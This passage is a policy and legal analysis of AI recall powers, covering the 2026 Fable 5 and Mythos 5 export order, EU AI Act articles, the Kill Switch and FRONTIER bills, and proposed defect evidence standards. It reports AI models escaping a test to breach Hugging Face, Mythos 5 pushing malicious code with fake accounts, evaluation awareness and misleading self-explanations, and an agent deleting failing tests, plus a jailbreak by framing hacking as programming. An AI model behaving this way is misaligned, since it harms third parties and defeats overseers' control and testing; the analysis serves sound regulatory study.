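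The other companies that called the White House might have had stronger evidence, but none has been made public, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the urgency of June 12, although the Commerce Department has not published CAISI's findings, and strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about what Amazon had obtained. The government could still reasonably have worried about what a more determined attacker would obtain, but it did not show that this worry was justified.

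### A fix that sends users to an older model

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 American institutions regained access. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

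Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report, and said it blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot judge whether the protection is worth the inconvenience.

The 99% figure also doesn't cover variations on the technique, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which should help it spot people who keep trying.

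When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so the fix does little to stop an attacker from getting the results Amazon got. The fix would be more useful if the technique could also have unlocked the harder tasks.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

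Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks, which left governments with no standard for when to act. It is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and the draft has four criteria. The last column below shows how Amazon's jailbreak rates on each, based on the public descriptions. These ratings are not Anthropic's.

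| Criterion | What makes the score high | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Users can do much more than existing tools allow | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Unknown |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or few attempts | Fairly low, because the researchers had to do several steps by hand |
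| Discoverability | The technique is well known or easy to find | Low at first, higher once people described it online |

A scale like this would have helped on June 12, if only because the two sides would have had to argue about breadth, the criterion on which they had the least evidence. The draft is not yet a recall standard, because it does not say how to combine the scores or what total would justify withdrawing a model. Capability gain also depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's score falls as rival models improve, even if the attacks it makes possible are just as harmful. Peer comparison had the same weakness in the X-car case.

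Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A regulator would want to act well before such an attack. The courts did not make NHTSA wait for injuries before acting on engine fires, although GM had admitted the defect in that case.

### Security experts, critics and supporters

On June 14, more than 80 security experts and executives signed an open letter, organized by Stamos, asking the administration to lift the controls. Two days later there were more than 100 signatories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They argued that defenders were losing a valuable tool while attackers could use other models, including Chinese ones. The number of signatories is limited evidence about the jailbreak, since Moussouris believed she was the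 only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

Many critics objected more to the procedure. Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that when the aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it has to do to get the plane flying again. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, drew a similar contrast with drug regulators in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. Drug regulators have to explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal. Ball blamed both sides, and thought Anthropic had been naive to release Fable without a clear go-ahead while it was fighting the administration on other issues.

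Allied governments had a different complaint, because some were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems and lost access overnight. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week earlier the president had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to switch off AI that the American military depends on.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warned that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to recalls. This is a real danger, because the case began when a company tested a partner's product and reported what it found. Carmakers have a similar incentive to keep quiet, so Congress made their reports compulsory.

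Most of the order's supporters were inside the administration, but few of its critics thought the government should have no such power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime but accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

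The best argument for acting quickly is that a developer can switch a hosted model back on intact, whereas nobody can undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid. That could justify a pause of a few days while experts checked Amazon's report. The argument is weaker for a pause of 19 days, and weaker still for a model that businesses already rely on. Fable had been out for only three days, but Stamos thought that pulling Opus 4.8 would have caused serious failures in companies' systems around the world.

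### The order beside a vehicle case

| Step | Vehicle defect case | Order of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated defect | NHTSA names the part, the failure and the vehicles | The letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Evidence disclosed | NHTSA releases the information behind its initial decision | The government published none |
| Chance to reply | The manufacturer can respond before the final decision | Anthropic had phone calls on the day and meetings afterwards |
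| Population affected | All vehicles in the class, which owners can usually keep driving | Foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice |
| How it ends | The manufacturer provides a remedy, or a court sets the order aside | "Until further notice" |

In most vehicle cases, the manufacturer has evidence that the government lacks. In this case, Anthropic had a copy of Amazon's report but could only infer that the government was relying on it. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence. It could test Amazon's examples on other models but could not answer whatever the other five companies had said.

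Even in the DTN air bag case, NHTSA allowed 15 days for comments. An urgent threat might not leave that much time, in which case the developer could reply only after the order. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily from June 12, but those meetings left no public record and had no deadline for a decision.

The order's nationality rule made little sense if the jailbreak was the hazard, because an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. In practice, the rule also reached well beyond the hazard, since people lost Fable for work that had nothing to do with security.

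Nobody outside the talks knows exactly why the order ended. Sacks had said that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. According to other accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which probably no developer can provide. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models when he withdrew the controls, but he did not say what had changed. By then Anthropic had added the classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models, more information about jailbreaks and computing power for its research. Another developer in the same position could not tell whether it needed to improve its safeguards or its relationship with the government.

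## Who could order an AI recall, and how the order could be challenged

In June 2026, the Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 using export law, which Congress did not design for recalling dangerous AI models. The European Union has had a power designed for that purpose since August 2026, and members of Congress and California's governor have proposed others. Under most of these powers, an AI model would stop first and its developer would then have to argue for its return, whereas vehicle law usually lets a car stay on the road until the government has proved its case.

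### What the European Union can already order

The EU's AI Act defines "recall" differently from American vehicle law. Under Article 3, recalling an AI system means getting it back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Switching off Fable 5 would therefore count as a recall. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market through the supply chain. The Act treats repair as a separate corrective action, so a remedy like the free brake repair in an American vehicle recall would not count as a recall under the Act.

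The Act also separates an AI system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, from the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities police most systems, under a procedure in Article 79:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and allows at most 15 working days.
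3. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country as a provisional measure.
4. Other member states and the European Commission have three months to object. If none does, the measure stands and the other countries have to follow it.

Article 79 requires the authority to find both a danger and a breach of the Act. The procedure is therefore more like an American recall for breaking a safety standard than a defect recall. Article 82 also lets authorities act against dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if they are high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing.

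The Commission oversees general-purpose models like Fable 5. Article 93 lets it "request" that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make its promises binding, which is similar to how NHTSA obtains influenced recalls.

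Article 93 oddly sets a vaguer condition for a recall, the most drastic measure, than for measures to reduce a risk. The Commission can demand risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate". The EU courts would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. A developer can sue in those courts, but the measure stays in force unless the judges suspend it.

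Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026, about seven weeks after the American order. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the requirements for high-risk systems, some until as late as August 2028. Any such delay leaves national authorities with fewer breaches to act on under Article 79 but does not affect the Commission's power over models. The EU has clear authority to remove a dangerous model, but it has no obvious way to do so within a day because Article 93 has no emergency timetable.

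### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

In the United States, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A power to stop a model goes much further. The most detailed bill devoted to such a power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026.

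A company is covered if it meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that contains one. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company that only publishes open-weight models would probably not be covered. Read literally, the revenue condition could also exempt every new model. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from a company's whole AI business, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could clarify this when it updates the definitions by rule.

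Covered firms would always have to be able to block particular accounts, cut off all users, stop a model from running and shut it down. CISA would have to consider requiring milder options, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities and returning to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

**Triggers.** The government could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident:

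- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

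Only the second trigger requires any harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear to pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum severity that would exclude it. The triggers are too narrow in another respect, because the government could act only after an incident had occurred, even if it had strong evidence that a disaster was about to happen. It is unclear whether the June jailbreak would have qualified, since people had got past the safeguards but no one had reported deaths or large losses.

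The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would decide whether to issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and usage data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm its compliance, which CISA would then verify through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The duty to preserve weights is valuable because it would stop the company from replacing the model before investigators could examine it.

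The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a recall order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to rule, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week and never get an explanation. It could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer.

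Challenges would go straight to an appeals court, much as the Senate Commerce Committee proposed for cars in 1973. Congress did not adopt that proposal. The judges would normally work from the agency's record instead of hearing witnesses. The bill sets no standard of review, so they would probably apply the usual deferential one and ask whether the decision was reasonable and supported by that record. The record might be thin, because the Secretary would have to describe the determination to Congress but would not have to give the company written reasons. The bill also does not require an end date or conditions for lifting the order.

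A company that violated an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum for other violations would be $2 million a day. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue. Minor breaches that a company corrected within 30 days would not count.

### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu and Moran cited a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as an example of the danger, but the bill was not a response to it. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, the draft is dated July 13, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were involved.

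OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their normal restrictions reduced. The models exploited an unknown vulnerability in OpenAI's internal software, reached the open internet and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence of changes to its public models or datasets.

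All four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that the whole episode took place during a structured test. OpenAI said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

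The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the models had left that environment. This is the better reading, just as a company that tests explosives on its own land is no longer just testing when debris lands on a neighbor's house. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and "outside of" could refer to either the activity or the place. A developer facing a fine of $20 million a day would have good reason to contest the government's reading. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence that ends the exemption as soon as a system enters or affects a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

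Even without the exemption, the government would have to identify a trigger. The damage seems to have been far below $100 million. Loss of control is the most likely trigger, because its definition includes altering safety restrictions without permission. OpenAI could reply that it had told the models to hack and that only their choice of target was unintended.

One of the models had also not been released. If CISA and the courts applied the bill's definitions to each model separately, an unreleased model would be exempt, because the developer does not offer it to third parties. A recall law limited to deployed models would have the same gap. Since a model can break into someone else's computers before it is released, the emergency power should cover internal use too.

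### Other proposals in Congress and California

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to it by giving help with certain weapons that is not otherwise publicly available, by committing something like a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

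The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then go to the federal district court in Washington, and after that to the D.C. Circuit. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

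The U.S. House of Representatives bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require each order to state the conditions for lifting it and any corrective action that would remove the danger. Anthropic had neither piece of information in June. An order could apply to particular users, uses or channels of access, so the Secretary could restrict a model's hacking ability while still letting it help with tax returns. The order would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer break it, which might include a cloud partner.

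Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the revised version with two newer proposals and found that all three would let the government block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The developer would bear the delay even if nobody suspected a problem. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles.
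- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. It would also provide emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the trigger as a "serious and immediate danger" and promises due process.

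None of these bills was law in early December 2026. Senator John Kennedy announced another kill switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect the AI bills then before them to advance.

California may move sooner. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which include letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). This is closer to vehicle law than the federal bills are, because NHTSA normally asks for a recall before it orders one. The proposal also gives the company a chance to suggest something less drastic. But a company could promise to act and then do little, so the law would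 need to define refusal and set a deadline measured in hours.

The recommendation also revives a dispute over whether developers must be able to shut down their models. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required this. He signed SB 53 a year later. The California Assembly's analysis of a 2025 draft of that bill stressed that it required developers only to disclose whether they had this ability. A shutdown order is of little use if the developer can't reliably carry it out, so California would also need to adopt SB 1047's requirement.

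### How the powers compare with vehicle law

| Law or bill | Who decides | On what finding | How fast | Who must go to court | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle defect law | NHTSA, then a district court if the maker resists | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk | Often years | The government, to enforce an order | Vehicles stay in use |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | A risky system that breaks the Act | At most 15 working days to correct it, after an evaluation | The company | The national measure stands |
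| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A recall is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed deadline | The developer | The request stands, with a risk of fines |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred | At once | The developer, within 60 days | The order stands, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | At once, on a preliminary determination | The developer, if a hearing does not help | The order stands for 45 days, or 90 if final |

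The last two columns matter most in practice because they show who gains from delay. In a vehicle case, the manufacturer gains. GM, for example, could keep fighting the steering-arm order while owners scrapped their Cadillacs. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government would gain, because even an order based on weak evidence would stay in force until the Secretary or a court lifted it. A model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months as competitors release better ones, so even a successful challenge could come too late to save the developer's market.

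### A short suspension that lapses

A law with two tracks could divide the burden of delay. On the first track, the regulator could suspend a model quickly on limited evidence, but the suspension would lapse after a short period unless the regulator made a full defect finding. The ordinary track would have no such time limit, and the model could stay in use while the two sides argued. The X-car ruling supports requiring proof for a recall while allowing the regulator to act earlier on suspicion.

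FRONTIER provides for two kinds of order, but both are emergency orders with the same trigger. The final order has an expiry date, though the Secretary could renew it every 90 days without ever proving a defect. Neither order could be used for a fault that might kill three people. An ordinary track would deal with lesser faults and lead to a lasting remedy.

In the June withdrawal, Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so FRONTIER's 45-day limit would not have shortened the outage. Within a week, skilled testers could probably have made a good start on finding out whether Amazon's technique worked on harder hacking tasks. A first suspension of ten days would have been enough. The regulator could extend it once, to perhaps 45 days, if its tests found a danger or the developer withheld what the testers needed.

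FRONTIER's trigger for an order might have helped Anthropic more than the bill's time limit. For weapons, the bill counts a model's help only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Under that test, Anthropic could have used its finding that weaker models could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable as a legal defense, and the Secretary would have had to answer it at a hearing.

The Hugging Face break-in is an easier case for a suspension because the developer loses only some research time when it stops internal tests for ten days, and hardly any customers notice. Waymo voluntarily adopted a similar restriction when it limited driving in flood-prone areas.

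In the Toyota investigation, NASA spent about four months on the throttle software and could not rule out a fault. If a suspected fault in an AI model were equally obscure, any short suspension would lapse before anyone knew whether the fault existed. Returning the model to full use would then be risky, but an indefinite suspension would let a regulator keep the model off without ever finding a fault. A reasonable compromise is to let the full suspension lapse and allow the regulator to keep a narrower restriction on the suspect ability, provided that it opens an ordinary defect case and a judge agrees.

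Both sides could try to manipulate the deadline. A developer could hand over its records slowly, so the deadline should be paused while it owes the regulator information. The regulator could let a suspension lapse and issue an identical one the next day, so the law should require new evidence for a second order. A court might also never examine a suspension that lasts only ten days, because judges often dismiss a case once the disputed order has ended, although they make an exception for short-lived orders that the government is likely to repeat. Congress could avoid the doubt by giving developers an explicit right to a ruling after the suspension ends.

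### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long allowed emergency orders without either when the danger is urgent and a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a power to close dangerous surface mines immediately. A mining company could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to respond within five days.

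The Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit but lets the Secretary meet it without responding. This matters because a hearing after the order is what justifies issuing it without one beforehand. The mining law also gave inspectors fairly specific criteria, while the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" could describe many ordinary malfunctions. The courts might well uphold the bill, but requiring a written answer and narrowing the definition would make it much safer from challenge. FRONTIER's hearing, with the burden on the Secretary, is a better model.

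Secret evidence, which Anthropic faced in June, is a harder problem. Some evidence about hacking or weapons has to stay secret, but judges can read classified material in private. The developer also has to know what went wrong in order to fix it, and the government can usually give the developer's cleared staff enough information to reproduce the failure.

### Free speech

An AI model produces text, so an order to stop it could restrict speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A developer could argue that the same protection covers a model's weights, or that users have a right to receive its answers. Courts have not settled either question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat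 a chatbot's output as speech.

The best reply is that a recall aimed at what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, has little to do with the ideas it expresses. The government generally has more freedom to regulate conduct that happens to involve speech than to suppress a message. This reply depends on the order being narrow, because disabling a whole model over its hacking ability would also cut off lawful conversations about politics, medicine and everything else. Restricting only particular uses, as FRONTIER allows, would therefore help an order survive in court. The law should also state that a model's opinions, including criticism of officials, can never be a defect.

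The objection to a recall order is stronger for open-weight models. An order to a hosted service stops something the company does, whereas a ban on publishing weights is closer to a ban on publication. The ban might also achieve little once people have downloaded the weights.

### Political abuse

The president can fire cabinet secretaries, and the government may have unrelated disputes with a developer. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration over other issues when it lost Fable and Mythos. Nothing public proves that the dispute caused the order, but the lack of published evidence made it impossible to rule out. FRONTIER would require the Secretary of Commerce to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but the Secretary would not need the under secretary's agreement to act.

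As safeguards, both FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act require reports to Congress, and FRONTIER also requires written findings and expiry dates. FRONTIER would make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which is meant to stop officials from using another law to avoid the safeguards. But the June letter cited the diversion of models to foreign military intelligence, and an official who gave that reason again could argue that export law still applied. To close the loophole, Congress would have to restrict the use of export controls against models already on the market, or make those controls subject to the same hearing and deadlines.

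Separating the technical finding from the political decision would also help. Congress could let the Secretary act alone to suspend a model for ten days, but require a technical body whose leaders are protected from dismissal to confirm the danger before any extension. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has relevant expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department and would need more independence to fill this role.

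Officials can also abuse a recall power by not using it, for instance to protect a favored company or a model that the military relies on. The Kill Switch Act gives only the developer a right to challenge the government's decision. Vehicle law has been more open to outsiders, as Ralph Nader's suit over the truck wheels showed. An AI law should let users and victims petition for an investigation and require a written answer that they can challenge in court.

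## What evidence should prove a defect in an AI model

Most existing and proposed recall powers for AI depend on an emergency or a broken rule. None includes a test for how many failures make a model defective when there is no emergency and the developer has broken no rule. Vehicle law has such a test, and most of it carries over to AI.

The following adaptation is a proposal that no legislature or court has adopted. A deployed model would have a safety defect if it had a significant number of failures in ordinary use or under foreseeable misuse, and those failures created an unreasonable risk of serious harm to people, property or computer systems. The regulator would have to prove the failures. The developer could then try to prove that unforeseeable misuse by users had caused them.

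### What counts as a failure

A truck wheel that breaks apart has plainly failed. A model's answers can't be checked against a design strength, so someone has to decide which answers count as failures, and that choice can change which model looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model to the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers, substantially more often than GPT-OSS.

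The best starting point for a recall law is whether the model did something it was not permitted to do. An agent fails if it changes, copies or deletes something that neither the user nor the system's owner allowed it to touch. A chatbot fails if it gives dangerous help that its safeguards should block. A wrong date in an essay would not count, just as peeling paint does not lead to a vehicle recall, because neither is a safety risk.

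Near misses should also count as evidence of a defect. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but still called the incident serious. If only completed attacks counted as failures, the total would depend on how alert the maintainer was.

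The regulator also has to decide which failures count as the same defect. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging whether a failure is new by asking whether the developer's existing fixes would have dealt with it. A recall case could similarly treat failures as one defect if a single repair should stop them all.

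### Which versions and safeguards to include

AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5, so the nine runs are good evidence about the underlying model but weak evidence about Fable 5 as the public used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. The affected population should therefore be a set of configurations, each including the model's weights, standing instructions, safeguards, tools and permissions.

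A product name is too coarse a unit for proving a defect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one release than between neighboring releases, and changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. A regulator that compared two releases by name alone could easily mistake this variation for a defect.

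The regulator could presume that every configuration sharing the weights and permissions involved in the failures has the defect. The developer could remove a configuration from the case by proving that it has a safeguard that prevents the failure. The regulator should also name a narrower group as a fallback, since the government lost the X-car case partly by trying to prove a defect in every car when its evidence was stronger for some of them.

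### How many failures are enough

If the number of failures alone could prove a defect, every popular model would eventually be found defective. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* points out that the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. A model that fails once in ten million sessions will therefore fail about 100 times in a billion. Using the failure rate alone would leave out severity. The significant-number test for vehicles avoids both mistakes by weighing several factors without a set percentage.

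Developers would still benefit from knowing roughly how much evidence would prove a defect. The numbers below are proposed starting points for confirmed failures affecting unrelated users. The regulator could depart from them if it gave written reasons.

| Severity | Example | Proposed starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An agent deletes files that the user can restore | Hundreds of failures, at a rate clearly above the baseline |
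| Serious | An agent permanently destroys a company's data | About ten failures, if a careful developer could have prevented them or the rate is probably above the baseline |
| Grave | A failure kills or seriously injures someone | Two or three failures, or one that testers can reproduce |
| Catastrophic | A model gives help that could kill large numbers of people | No field failure, if testers can reproduce the fault and show how it could lead to the harm |

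These numbers are judgments, and another author could defend five or 20 where the table has ten. They have some support in practice, since NHTSA's order on the DTN inflators followed 12 ruptures, and carmakers have recalled small batches of other inflators after only one. The required number falls as severity rises because each extra failure the regulator waits for does more damage.

The threshold for opening an investigation should be much lower and, as with vehicles, require no minimum number of reports. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports that the agency received 75,267 complaints in 2019, found that 32,482 needed a closer look, and conducted only 88 formal investigations. Manufacturers often agreed to a recall before a formal investigation was necessary.

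### Which baseline to use

The previous version of the same product is usually the best baseline, because the developer has logs for both versions and the users and their tasks are likely to be similar. However, the previous version may also have been defective.

Other developers' models help show whether a failure was avoidable. If three agents ask before deleting a database and a fourth does not, its developer will struggle to argue that the technology was not ready. But comparing models will not reveal a fault that the whole industry shares, and the regulator would need every company to count failures in the same way.

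A human baseline is more useful for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether an agent has a defect. If people doing the same job destroy more data than the agent, withdrawing the agent could make customers worse off, and the regulator should take that into account. But that would not show that the agent has no defect, just as human drivers' violations did not excuse Waymo's cars for passing school buses.

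When a failure is as unmistakable as a broken wheel, the regulator should not need a baseline at all.

### When a jailbreak is foreseeable misuse

A truck maker has to allow for the overloading it should expect, and an AI developer should expect people to attempt jailbreaks. NHTSA reasoned the same way about hackers in the draft of its 2016 bulletin on software. According to ArentFox Schiff's *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies*, the agency wrote that even before any attack "it is foreseeable that hackers will try to exploit cybersecurity vulnerabilities". A flaw that gave them remote access to a car's critical safety systems could therefore require a recall. NHTSA left cybersecurity to later guidance in the final version, so this reasoning carries less weight than the rest of the bulletin.

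Treating every successful jailbreak as proof of a defect would go too far. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, so a regulator with such a rule could recall any model it disliked. But developers have been making jailbreaks harder. The time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Developers would have less reason to continue this work if the law excused all jailbreaks as abuse by users.

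The proposed rule combines effort and severity. A jailbreak would be foreseeable misuse if a likely attacker had the skill, time and money to find or copy it. Someone who wants help with a petty fraud may give up after an hour, while a group that wants a biological weapon may keep trying for months, so safeguards against the second have to withstand much more effort. The developer could defend itself by proving that the technique took far more effort than any likely attacker would spend, just as GM could have defended itself against an owner who loaded 12,000 pounds onto a pickup. The developer would lose this defense once somebody published the technique.

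A jailbreak's low success rate per attempt should not be a defense by itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that seemingly ineffective jailbreaks produce harmful answers when repeated enough times. A short program can repeat a request thousands of times.

Amazon's technique of presenting security work to Fable 5 as ordinary programming would clearly be foreseeable. The dispute would then be about severity, and Anthropic could cite its finding that weaker models did the same work.

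### Whether the cause must be known

Vehicle regulators can prove a defect without explaining why the part fails, and AI regulators would need that rule even more. After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI each found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have detected that they were being tested. If two expert teams with access to the model cannot agree on the cause, a court should not require the regulator to establish it to prove a defect. The cause still matters for the repair, because replacing Mythos 5 with a model that merely recognizes tests would leave the fault in place.

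A model's own explanation is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model back into simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

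Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state, may eventually provide better evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a review of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, describes how an investigator with such tools examined each transcript and a second AI system scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behavior. Such readings can support a defect case but are not yet enough to prove one on their own.

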